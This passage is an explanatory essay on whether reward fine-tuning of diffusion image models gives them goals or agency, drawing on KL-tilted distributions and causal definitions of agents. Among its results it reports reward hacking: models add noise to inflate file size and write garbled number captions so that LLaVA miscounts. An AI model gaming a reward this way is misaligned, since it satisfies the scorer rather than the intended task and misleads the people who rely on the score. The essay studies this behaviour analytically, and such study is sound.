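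They then compared two kinds of mistake. Some were visible, such as a second 7 in a row that already had one among its clues. Others were hidden: they broke no rule directly but didn't fit the puzzle's only solution, so a solver would have to work out the consequences to find them. Early in the chain, the ordinary model left hidden mistakes in place more often than visible ones, by 15 to 20 percentage points or more. The gap was 3.2 points for the model with the Thinker. Results were similar on mazes, where a visible mistake was a missing piece of the path and a hidden one was a turn into a dead end.

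So the ordinary denoiser mostly repairs visible errors and is much worse at repairing errors that only become apparent later. The modified model repairs both kinds better, but it has the clues at every step, so it may be solving the puzzle again instead of correcting its earlier attempt.

### What could reinforcement learning add?

None of this evidence depends on reinforcement learning. Skierś and colleagues trained both their models only to reconstruct correct pictures, so the repairs and backtracking came from imitation. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on examples, as did Razlighi and colleagues, but both teams started with large released models whose earlier training may have included other methods. The Sudoku results are therefore the clearest evidence on this point.

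Imitation can produce something like foresight. Some chess puzzles are solved by a sacrifice, whose benefit comes only several moves later. On these puzzles, Razlighi and colleagues' model found the right move after one denoising step 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% for copying the move from the most similar training position. They also trained one model to draw only the first move through a maze and another to draw the whole route. The first model's move depended only on walls within two cells, while the second model's first move depended on walls up to twelve cells away.

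But this is foresight about the game in the picture. The model found the sacrifices in one denoising step, so any looking ahead it did happened within a single run of the network. The result doesn't support the idea that one denoising step prepares for the next.

Reinforcement learning could change that in principle. Ordinary training never runs a whole chain, so it never adjusts an early step based on how that step affects later ones. DDPO runs the whole chain, and the early steps it reinforces include some that helped by setting up later steps. An early step in a fine-tuned model may therefore be there because of its effects, although the training algorithm selected it, after the result was known.

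Theory also supports this. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* explains that, with a KL penalty, the ideal fine-tuned model takes the original model's steps plus a push toward half-finished images of higher value (its formula uses a slightly different average of the rewards). A network could learn this push without ever calculating a value.

Researchers would have to look inside a fine-tuned network to find out whether it does more than this. Finding information about the value there wouldn't be enough. The stitched model gets its value estimates from the internal activity of a frozen diffusion network that was not trained on the reward in question, so a denoiser can carry this information without using it to choose anything. A better test would change only the part of the activity that represents the value and see whether the network then produces a different layout. If it did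 so after reinforcement learning but not before, that would be evidence that training had taught it to choose.

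## Does training on a reward give the model a goal?

Suppose a student copies the answers to her homework. When the teacher makes copying impossible, she steals the answer key. We conclude that she wants the grade, because the grade is the only thing the two methods have in common. Diffusion models fine-tuned on a reward have taken shortcuts similar to her copying.

### Ways of scoring that no one asked for

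When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, their model began adding sharp edges and fine-grained noise to its pictures of animals. JPEG compresses smooth areas well and random detail badly, so these changes made the files larger. With more training, the animals disappeared, leaving only noise. When the researchers rewarded small files, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left.

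In the other well-known case, the prompts specified a number of animals, and the reward depended on LLaVA's descriptions of the pictures. The model learned to put text resembling the number on the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA used the writing as evidence of the count, so the picture scored well.

A goal would explain both cases. A system that wanted a high score would use whatever produced one, whether or not the result was what people intended.

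Training also improved results on prompts the models had never trained on, so they had learned more than a separate response to each prompt. Black and colleagues trained a model for aesthetic scores on 45 animals, then tested it on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. Scores rose for both groups, though less for the objects. Another model was trained on prompts for animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes, and it also got better at "a duck taking an exam".

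One side effect fits the goal explanation less well. Nearly all the pictures of animals doing things became more cartoon-like, although the reward didn't specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognize, which would have raised the score. Or the model may already have associated chess-playing animals with cartoons because its original training data mostly showed them that way. The pictures would look the same in either case, so we can't tell from them which changes raised the reward.

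### Reweighting what the model could already make

The main alternative explanation is that training only changes how often the model produces each image it could already make. This explanation can be stated exactly when training includes a KL penalty.

Let p be the original model's distribution over images and q the distribution after fine-tuning. With a penalty of strength β, training tries to maximize

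Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the original model. Now define a third distribution:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log( p*(x)/p(x) ) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the terms with p cancel, and the quantity to maximize becomes

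β log Z − β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p*(x) )

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum is the KL divergence from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*. The best possible result of training is therefore p*, the reward-tilted distribution.

For example, suppose that a model can make only three images and that β is 1.

| Image | Original probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
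|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.37 |

The average reward rises from 0.4 to about 1.02. Always making image C would earn a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10, or about 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The tilted distribution has a total of 0.68.

We could get the same result without training, by using rejection sampling. We draw an image from the original model and always keep it if it's C, keep it with probability 0.37 if it's B, and keep it with probability 0.14 if it's A. If we don't keep it, we draw again. The images we keep follow the tilted distribution exactly, and each takes about 3.7 draws on average. Uehara and colleagues point out that this method is efficient only if the original model makes high-reward images reasonably often.

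A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N images and keeps the one with the highest reward. With N = 4, the probabilities for A, B and C are 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34, which is close to the tilted distribution but not the same. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* gives the tilted distribution as the target both for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and for methods that steer the model during generation without changing its weights.

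Rejection sampling selects a network's high-scoring images without changing the network, so the network can't acquire a goal from the reward. The selected images still look like the output of a system that favors high scores. High-scoring images alone therefore don't show that training has given a network a goal.

The formula can account for the turtles too. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use it to compare any two images:

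p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = ( p(x₁) / p(x₂) ) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

Suppose the original model draws six turtles 100 times as often as it draws eight turtles with a garbled caption, and the captioned picture scores one point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the uncaptioned picture is still about 37 times as common as the captioned one after training. With β = 0.1, the captioned picture is about 220 times as common as the uncaptioned one. A scoring error and a weak penalty are therefore enough to turn a rare output into the usual one.

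But the formula describes only the distribution of images, not how the network produces them. A network that did pursue a high reward could produce the same distribution. So we can explain the images without assuming the network has a goal, but the formula doesn't rule out that it has one.

### Training with a weak penalty or none

DDPO has no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to the models that produced noise and misspelled turtles, but it does show the effect of weakening the penalty. In the three-image example, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of image C from 0.37 to more than 0.999. With no penalty, the ideal result is to make only the highest-scoring image, however rare it was originally.

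In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) used DDPO to fine-tune a face-generating model on aesthetic scores. They then made 1,000 images with the original model and 1,000 with the fine-tuned one, using the same random seeds. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and the fine-tuned model's images clustered tightly around the original model's highest-scoring face.

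Real training stops before it reaches the ideal result. Black and colleagues picked by hand the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate and used that version for their example pictures. The final model therefore depends partly on when someone stops the training, which the formula does not include.

Even with a penalty, training may not reach the tilted distribution. Uehara and colleagues state a theorem that penalizing each denoising step leads to the same p* as penalizing finished images. The theorem assumes that training can change every step freely, including the distribution of the starting noise. DDPO and Flow-GRPO keep that distribution fixed, and a real network can't adjust each step independently. The two penalties led to different answers in the earlier toy example because training could change only a single number.

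Researchers have disagreed about what the penalty does in practice. Black and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it may be equivalent to stopping training early. In that case, every model would follow the same path toward reward hacking, and the penalty would only slow its progress.

Liu and colleagues trained models using Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the original. Both versions reached 0.95 on GenEval. On DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, the original model scored 4.07, compared with 4.01 after training with the penalty and 2.77 after training without it. When the reward was PickScore, removing the penalty didn't hurt quality, but different starting noise began to produce nearly identical pictures. The penalty made training take longer, but it also changed the resulting model, as we would expect if it sets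 a different target.

He and colleagues measured the downside of the penalty by training each version for 2,000 steps. HPSv3, in the table below, is a network trained on human preferences, and it was not used to train any of the versions.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Trained with no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
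| Trained with a penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Trained with GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

(The version with a penalty on every image also skipped the usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards, but skipping it had little effect on the GenEval and HPSv3 scores in a run without the penalty.)

GARDO applies the penalty to only about a tenth of the images. It picks those that the training reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do, since their high scores are the most likely to come from a mistake in the reward. It also updates the reference model during training, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the network back to where it began. Finally, it gives more credit to good images that differ from the others in their group.

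The versions in the second and fourth rows have the same GenEval score, but people would probably like one version's pictures much more than the other's. We couldn't tell from the reward alone which model had degraded its images to get it. For the same reason, a high reward is weak evidence about whether a model is pursuing the reward.

### Can selection match training?

If fine-tuning only reweights the original model's images, drawing enough images from that model and keeping the best should match the fine-tuned model's results. Two papers from November 2026 tested this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO.

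*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model with the original on 398 new prompts. According to two automatic judges, a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 68.0% of the prompts, versus 41.2% for the original. Someone who could always pick out a correct image when there was one would need 7.5 images from the original model to match one from the fine-tuned model.

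That average combines two very different results. In one test, people looked through the original model's images one by one until they found a correct one. For the 319 prompts that didn't mention position, three images from the original model were about as likely to include a correct one as a single image from the fine-tuned model was to be correct. The other 79 prompts specified where one object should be, such as to the left of another. Eight images from the original model included a correct one for 52% of these, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%.

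Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found the same division using the 553 official GenEval prompts. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colors, one image from the fine-tuned model was as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 images from the original. They call this "sharpening" because the original model could already produce a correct image for nearly all these prompts within 32 tries.

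For spatial relations, fine-tuning raised the share of correct images from 16% to 94%. Even with 128 tries per prompt, the original model solved only 89% of the prompts, fewer than the fine-tuned model solved in one try. On the 31 prompts that the original model never solved in 32 tries, the fine-tuned model was right 93% of the time, which Zhang and Liu call "unlocking".

They judged the images with the same detector that supplied the training reward, which is a reason for caution. In Bhatnagar's study, a similar detector accepted 90% of the fine-tuned images that people considered correct, but only 79% of the correct images selected from the original model. Such a detector exaggerates the benefit of training. But people in that study also saw a very large gap on position prompts, so the detector can't explain the whole difference.

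Reweighting can make a rare success common, but in its simplest form it should multiply the odds of success by the same factor for every prompt. If a correct image earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, that factor is exp(1/β) under the tilted distribution. Raising a success rate from 50% to 95% requires a factor of 19, while raising one from 1% to 93% requires about 1,300, so no single β could explain both increases.

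Bhatnagar tested this directly. On average, training multiplied the odds of success by about six. If it had done so for every prompt, the fine-tuned model would have been right 61.5% of the time, but it was right 68.0% of the time. The gains also varied between prompts far more than expected by chance. Part of the reason may be that Flow-GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. In a group of 24 images, a single success has an advantage of 4.8, while 12 successes have an advantage of 1 each.

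Zhang and Liu propose a further reason, that all prompts share the same weights. On the 31 prompts that the original model never solved in 32 tries, it drew both objects in 28% of a larger set of images, but arranged them as asked in only 5% of those. The fine-tuned model did so in 98%. Zhang and Liu think the original model made little use of words like "left of" on any prompt. Correcting this on prompts it sometimes got right would then also help on prompts it had always got wrong. They didn't measure this effect inside the network, but it would explain why success after training hardly depended on how often the original model had succeeded. Relation prompts that it had solved 0, 1–2, 3–8 or 9–16 times out of 32 all reached success rates between 91% and 97%.

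Training can add more than selecting from the original model's images realistically could, at least for some skills. Given 1,024 tries on the 20 prompts that only the fine-tuned model had solved, Bhatnagar's original model solved 10. It could already produce correct images for those 10, but very rarely. For the others, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza, it produced no correct image.

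### A new skill or a new goal?

A skill is different from a goal. A spelling checker can correct sentences its programmers never tested without wanting people to spell well.

If training had given the model a general aim, such as putting objects wherever the prompt says, we might expect that aim to apply to new objects right away. Zhang and Liu trained their own version on relation prompts that used 60 of the 80 kinds of object in GenEval. They tested it on prompts that the original model had failed in all 32 tries. After training on 78,000 images, the model succeeded 45% of the time when both objects were in its training prompts, but only 14% when neither was. Training on another 17,000 images didn't narrow the gap.

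Their training runs were small, and they ran each one only once. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which also held out 20 kinds of object, accuracy on position prompts with the unfamiliar objects rose from 26% to 84%. After training on two to four objects, their model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. When He and colleagues trained on one to nine objects, GARDO raised accuracy at drawing ten from 1% to 38%. These skills can become quite general, but they seem to spread gradually from the cases the model has practiced.

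Bhatnagar also tested at which denoising steps the fine-tuned network makes a difference, using 33 prompts that had improved a lot. When the fine-tuned network took the first 8 of 40 steps and the original network took the rest, 89% of the improvement remained, compared with only 30% when the original network went first. Barceló and colleagues switched between networks in a similar way and also found that early steps mattered most.

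This means that a network with no training on the reward can run the last four fifths of the denoising steps with little loss. If the fine-tuned network were pursuing the reward throughout the chain, by monitoring the picture and correcting it, replacing it after eight steps should hurt the results more. It seems more likely that training changed the layouts the network tends to start with. The network could still be pursuing a goal in only the first eight steps, though, when the layout settles.

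Asked for "a purple bear", the fine-tuned model drew a purple toy from every seed that Zhang and Liu tried, and the detector rejected them all because it classes toys as teddy bears. A version trained without the KL penalty drew a purple animal every time and passed. Training could therefore produce the animal, but the model trained with the penalty never drew one instead of the toy. It had no information, while making the picture, that the detector would reject a toy.

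### Turner's argument about reward

In policy gradient methods, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to set how much to strengthen whatever the network just did. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that people mistake reward for a prize that the system receives and comes to want.

One of Turner's examples is a system that earns reward for putting trash in a trash can. Its network responds to the trash and the can as it does this, and the reward strengthens those responses, such as grabbing trash that comes into view. The system may end up reliably putting trash away without pursuing reward, because nothing in this process requires it to form a concept of reward or a desire for it. Turner accepts that a system could come to pursue reward, but he argues that we shouldn't assume it will.

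His description closely fits DDPO, since the score only scales the weight updates and is never an input to the denoiser. The turtle captions probably began by accident. Image models often produce letter-like marks, and some would occasionally have looked enough like the right number to affect LLaVA's description. Those images scored a little better, so the update made similar marks more likely. The next batch had more of them, and some were more legible. After enough rounds, the model was writing "sixx ttutttas", but the network never needed to represent LLaVA or its score.

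A good reply is that blind selection can still produce goals. Natural selection keeps whatever helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, and it has produced animals that really want food, warmth and company. Few of them want to maximize their number of descendants, which fits Turner's claim that what a process selects for needn't become the aim of what it produces. Likewise, a denoiser might have acquired some aim of its own, such as getting a number onto the picture, without wanting a high score from LLaVA.

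Turner's argument counts against reward being the model's goal, but it doesn't rule out other goals. He expects that training can give a system values, and that the reward shapes those values but isn't necessarily one of them. To decide whether the denoiser has any goal, we have to ask whether its training favored goals over habits.

Training on a reward could plausibly give the model a goal. A single mechanism that estimated how well half-finished pictures were likely to score, then steered toward the better ones, would be useful on every prompt. The model may already contain the information this mechanism would need, as the stitched value model suggests.

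The rewards in these experiments had simpler solutions than pursuing a goal. Adding noise makes an image file larger whatever the picture shows, and writing a number in the image raises the counting reward for ducks as well as turtles. Animals need goals because their environment keeps changing. A fox that only repeated the movements that caught yesterday's rabbit would starve. A denoiser doesn't face a changing environment, so habits work well and training probably won't produce anything more complicated.

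### Blocking the route to the reward

The student's second method convinced us that she wanted the grade. We could test a fine-tuned model similarly by blocking its usual way of earning a high reward and seeing whether it finds another.

One version would use a model that has learned to write numbers above its animals. A researcher would freeze the weights, find the internal features that are active when the model draws letters, and suppress them from the first denoising step onward, much as *DifFRACT* removed cats from pictures. The model would then make several hundred pictures, and LLaVA would score them as before.

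If writing the number is only a habit, the model should draw the same eight turtles without a caption, and the score should fall. If the writing served some goal, the model should recover part of the score in another way, perhaps by drawing the right number of turtles or arranging pebbles into the shape of a 6.

File size would be an even cleaner test because it doesn't depend on a judge that can make mistakes. A filter could block the model's usual noise by removing the finest detail from the half-finished picture after every step. A model pursuing large files might then switch to coarser patterns or crowd the picture with objects.

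Both tests would need controls. The original model should go through the same suppression, because removing letters might leave more room for turtles in any model's images. The researcher should also search the images from training for the new route. If training had already rewarded some pictures with pebbles in the shape of a 6, the model could have learned to draw them then, and the captions could have kept them from appearing more often. It would also help to confirm beforehand that the model can draw six turtles, because it must be able to take another route.

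A failure to recover would be weaker evidence than a success. To recover, the denoiser would have to detect from the half-finished picture that the caption was missing and that this mattered, and a model might have a goal and still be unable to do this.

The weights also need to stay frozen. If DDPO kept running while the letters were blocked, the pictures would probably soon score well in some new way, because the training algorithm would generate variations and reinforce the ones that worked. That would show that the training process can get around an obstacle, but the network might still be unable to do so on its own.

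## Is the agent the model or the process that trains it?

If a researcher blocked a model's usual way of getting the reward while DDPO kept running, training would probably produce another, even if the frozen network couldn't find one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of difference, counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world.

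A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. To tell the rock from the firm, we have to change the situation and see whether the behavior changes too, since both may do well in the current one.

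### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Finding it is worth 1, and missing it is worth 0.

In each trial, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call the choice, the position and the reward object-level variables. Each one has a mechanism variable, the rule that determines it. For the choice, this is the mouse's policy; for the position, how slippery the ice is; and for the reward, where the cheese tends to be.

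If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. It would also start going left if we kept the cheese as it was and made the ice so bad that the mouse usually slipped to the wrong side. If we made both changes, the mouse would do best by going right again.

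The definition concerns lasting changes to the mechanisms, which the mouse must be able to learn about, perhaps from repeated trials. If we secretly move the cheese in a single trial, the mouse will go right as usual, but this doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

A further check rules out changes in behavior with other causes. Suppose a coin flip decides where the mouse ends up, whatever it chooses. A mouse that chose its actions to get the cheese would then have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. If its policy changed anyway, the change wasn't due to what its choices could achieve.

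Humans pass this test easily, but a thermostat fails because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. In reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but say that the learned policy, once frozen, generally isn't one.

### Two training runs from the same model

For DDPO, the object-level graph is prompt → image → reward. The image's mechanism is the denoiser and its sampler, and the reward's mechanism is the reward function. The training process passes the test if changing the reward function changes the denoiser, and does so because images affect the reward.

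Black and colleagues made almost exactly this change in their file-size experiments. Two runs started from the same model, but one rewarded small files and the other large ones. The first model learned to smooth its pictures, and the second learned to add noise. Both runs used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the difference. Black and colleagues chose file size partly because captions rarely mention it, so people can't ask for it in a prompt.

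To apply the further check, suppose every image gets a score of 5. DDPO subtracts the average score for the prompt, which leaves 0 for every image, so the weights don't change. The same would happen if every image got an 8. The training process therefore responds to the reward function only when images affect the reward, just as the mouse responds to the cheese only when its choices matter.

Suppose we train a model to make small files, freeze its weights, and then switch to rewarding large files. Given the same prompt and the same random noise, the network makes the same picture as before, because neither the reward function nor the score is among its inputs. The frozen model therefore fails the test that its training process passes.

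Dividing a system into mechanisms and object-level variables isn't always this easy. The researcher Ryan Carey, commenting on *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zac Kenton's forum post introducing the paper, objected that physical systems don't come with such a division. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that repetition can supply the division.

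The paper illustrates this with a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, which affects how it chooses in the next round. If we follow many rounds and leave out the individual choices and rewards, we see only that the reward mechanism affects the policy. DDPO has the same structure, since the model's weights change only after it finishes a batch of images.

Training with AWM or DiffusionNFT would pass the same test, even though neither method treats the denoising steps as actions. So any agency the training process has by this definition doesn't come from treating denoising as a Markov decision process.

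In the master's thesis *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, which models the learning process over time, Ånestrand (2024) says that an agent should adapt until its behavior settles and start adapting again if its environment changes. Black and colleagues' two file-size runs didn't test whether behavior would adapt again, because both began with the original model. A stricter experiment would train a model to make small files, reverse the reward halfway through, and continue training. This would probably work, since the algorithm doesn't depend on which reward came first. But if the model's images had all become nearly identical by then, training would have little variation to work with.

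### Is the test fair to the frozen model?

Perhaps the frozen denoiser fails the test only because there is no way to give it information about the new reward. A mouse would also fail if it couldn't find out where the cheese had gone.

We could try to indicate the current reward in the prompt. If we trained one model on both file-size rewards, with the word "small" or "large" in each prompt to match, changing the word would change the model's pictures even after we froze it. But if we changed the reward and forgot to change the word, the frozen model would keep making the wrong kind of picture indefinitely. A mouse misled by a sign would also go the wrong way at first, but it would then fail to find the cheese and could learn from that.

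Fixed weights are only part of the problem. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that the large models inside today's AI agents are also fixed functions when in use. These agents can still work out new courses of action from a goal, their observations and their memory. If a tool stops working, for example, the agent can read the error message and try another. The frozen denoiser gets no comparable feedback on what its pictures have achieved.

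*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later work by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including some of the earlier paper's authors, uses the word "agent" more loosely. Its list of agents runs from bacteria to governments and includes reinforcement learning policies. It treats adaptation as a matter of degree, and speed is one of the things that can vary. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. DDPO falls between these, since Black and colleagues' runs took about four hours to process 50,000 images. The frozen denoiser doesn't adapt to a new reward at all, so it would rank at the bottom on speed.

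The 2026 paper *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* seems to take the opposite view, because it uses the word "agent" for the product of training. However, it defines an agent as a map from distributions to policies, so an agent supplies a policy for each way the world might work. A frozen denoiser is only one policy. The DDPO algorithm is much closer to such a map, because it can turn the same starting model into different denoisers for different rewards.

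### Does ordinary training count as well?

Pretraining has no reward, but it does have a loss, the squared error of the predicted noise. We can therefore draw another graph: noisy image → prediction → loss.

The training process also passes the test. If we changed the loss so that the best prediction was the noise with its sign reversed, training would produce a network that predicted the reversed noise. If we made the loss the same for every prediction, the network would learn nothing.

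An example from Kenton and colleagues supports this reading. They describe a system in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose an action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the prediction. They count the critic as an agent, although it optimizes only the accuracy of its predictions. Training a denoiser to predict noise also minimizes squared prediction error.

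By the same reasoning, a program that fits a straight line to data would be an agent if it refitted the line when the data changed. Some readers will think this shows the definition is too broad. Ånestrand warns that a mechanism can adapt without optimizing for anything in its environment, but this caveat doesn't exclude the line-fitting program, which does optimize something.

Reinforcement learning therefore changes what the training process adapts to, not whether it is an agent. Ordinary training never makes a finished image, so it can't respond to the effects of finished images. If people came to prefer smaller files, training on the same pictures with the same loss would produce the same kind of model. DDPO does respond to the effects of finished images, to the extent that they show up in the score.

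### Does the agency belong to the designers?

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat counts as an agent if we include the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. In his reply to Carey, Everitt says that the thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". He contrasts it with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

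DDPO can respond to things that the researchers who wrote the algorithm and chose the reward don't know, whereas the thermostat's designers have to know about a change before they can respond to it. This difference counts against the argument that DDPO is like the thermostat and that the researchers are the real agents.

The misspelled turtle captions show that the adaptation did not depend on what the researchers intended. If it had, the model would have learned to draw six turtles. Training also adapted the model to the aesthetic scorer as it really was, including a mistake that the researchers discovered only later.

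This is a good reason to treat the training process as more than an extension of its designers, although its ability to adapt is narrower than theirs. If small files stopped being useful, the researchers could choose a different reward, because they respond to what the pictures are for. DDPO would continue to make the files smaller, because it responds only to the pictures' scores. Both the researchers and the algorithm can count as agents, depending on which variables we include in the graph, but neither's ability to adapt is in the denoiser's weights.

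### Steering a frozen model

A frozen denoiser can still be part of a system that adapts without training. For example, *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to steer a diffusion model with any differentiable scoring network.

At each denoising step, the sampler uses the network's noise prediction to estimate the finished image, and a separate network judges the estimate. The judgment takes the form of a loss, which is low when the image meets the chosen criterion. The sampler then adjusts the noise prediction:

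adjusted prediction = original prediction + s(t) · ∇loss

The gradient shows how the loss would change if the current noisy image changed slightly, and s(t) sets the strength of the guidance. The sampler removes the predicted noise from the image, so adding the gradient to that prediction moves the image toward a lower loss.

The single black or white pixel from the discussion of planning shows the effect. Suppose its value is −0.1 halfway through the chain. The estimate of the finished pixel is about −0.2, and with a deterministic sampler it will end up black. Guidance that favors white pushes the value up, and a push of more than 0.1 makes the pixel white. Guidance that favors black pushes the value down.

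The ordinary denoising chain couldn't correct for a disturbance that sent the pixel toward the wrong color, but a guided chain sometimes can, though only early in denoising. If the pixel's value is −0.7 when t is 0.2, the estimate is so close to −1 that a small change in the pixel hardly affects it. The gradient is then practically zero, so the guidance has almost no effect.

Bansal and colleagues guided the same frozen Stable Diffusion model with several networks. One compared the image with a written description, another checked where objects were, and another recognized faces. Changing the criterion changed the images without any retraining. If the loss were the same for every image, its gradient would be zero and the guidance would do nothing. The guided system therefore passes both parts of the test that the frozen denoiser fails on its own.

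Black and colleagues compared universal guidance with DDPO, using the aesthetic predictor for both. The prompt was "wolf", and each score in the table is an average over 50 images.

| System | Aesthetic score | Do its images change if the scorer changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, frozen | 5.95 | No |
| Original model with universal guidance | 6.14 | Yes, from the next image |
| Model fine-tuned with DDPO, then frozen | 6.63 | No |

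Guidance raised the score by 0.19, and DDPO raised it by 0.68 after scoring 20,000 images. The test used only one prompt because guidance took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model. Black and colleagues also used guidance settings recommended for a different task, copying an artistic style, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Even so, the guided system, which scores lower, is the one that adapts to a new reward. If we replaced the aesthetic predictor with a network that preferred plain photographs, the guided system would steer its next image toward them, while the model trained with DDPO would go on making artistic wolves. A system's score on one reward is therefore a poor guide to whether it would respond to a different one.

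The guided system includes the scorer, the sampler and the denoiser. The denoiser is the same network that scores 5.95 without guidance, and it still only predicts noise. One could also object that replacing the scorer changes the system itself rather than the effects of its actions, so it is more like changing what the mouse likes to eat than like moving the cheese.

Suppose only the effects change, because a faulty printer inverts the colors of every picture before anyone sees it. The guided system would continue as before, like the thermostat with the rewired heater, because its scorer judges each picture before it is printed. DDPO could adapt to the printer if people scored the printed pictures, because it needs only their scores, not a description of what the printer does.

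## Which accounts of agency would count the model as an agent?

The frozen denoiser fails the causal test because it keeps making the same pictures after the reward changes. But that test reflects only one account of agency, and the denoiser might qualify under another. We can also apply each account to simpler things, such as the routine for finding square roots, and to a diffusion model that no one has trained on a reward. If those also qualify, the denoiser's status as an agent has little to do with Markov decision processes.

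### Agents that keep themselves going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) takes the living cell as its main example and sets three conditions for agency. First, an agent must be an individual, meaning it maintains its own boundary and doesn't need an observer to draw one. A cell qualifies because it makes and repairs its own membrane, but a gas in a container doesn't, because the container holds it together. Second, an agent must be the source of its activity. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. Third, the activity must follow a norm that comes from the agent itself. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's body, but they aren't actions because they serve no norm of the patient's.

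A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. Abel and colleagues build on this account and split its last condition into having a goal and adjusting one's behavior to pursue it.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes, each of which depends on another process in the network and makes another possible. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps the chemicals together and the chemicals rebuild the membrane. The denoiser doesn't meet this definition, because nothing it does keeps its weights in existence. The steps of a denoising chain come a little closer, since each step in the middle depends on the one before it and makes the next one possible. But the first step doesn't depend on any earlier step, and the last doesn't make any further step possible, so the steps don't form a loop as the processes in a cell do.

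A system can be the source of an activity without doing all the work. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird changes how the wind carries it by moving its wings slightly. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a system that alters the conditions of its own interaction with its surroundings. The denoiser changes the picture, but it can't change how much noise the sampler adds, how many steps there are, or when a run begins and ends.

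The denoiser also has no norm of its own. A bacterium that swims away from its food may die, but a denoiser that ruins a picture is in the same condition as before. The picture is a failure for the person who asked for it. Fine-tuning doesn't change this, because researchers choose the reward and the network's continued existence doesn't depend on its score.

On this account, the denoiser isn't an agent, but not simply because it isn't alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents made of other self-sustaining processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran again bases agency on systems that maintain themselves.

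This account also excludes many machines that do interact with their surroundings. The robot that detected a misaligned peg and corrected it would probably fail, since it doesn't maintain itself either. We can therefore use the account to distinguish a diffusion model from a bacterium, but not to decide whether denoising steps are more like a robot's movements or a calculator's arithmetic.

### Systems that reliably reach a target

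Alex Flint sets a much weaker requirement in the essay *The ground of optimization*. He defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. He considers the process as a whole and doesn't assume that it contains a separate agent doing the optimizing.

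The square-root routine fits this definition when it runs on a computer. Suppose it has reached 1.4167 and someone changes that guess to 3. The next guesses are 1.8333, 1.4621 and 1.4150, so it is soon back near the square root of 2.

Whether a denoising chain fits depends on the target we name. The single pixel from the discussion of planning always ends up black or white, so it fits if the target set contains both colors but not if it contains only white.

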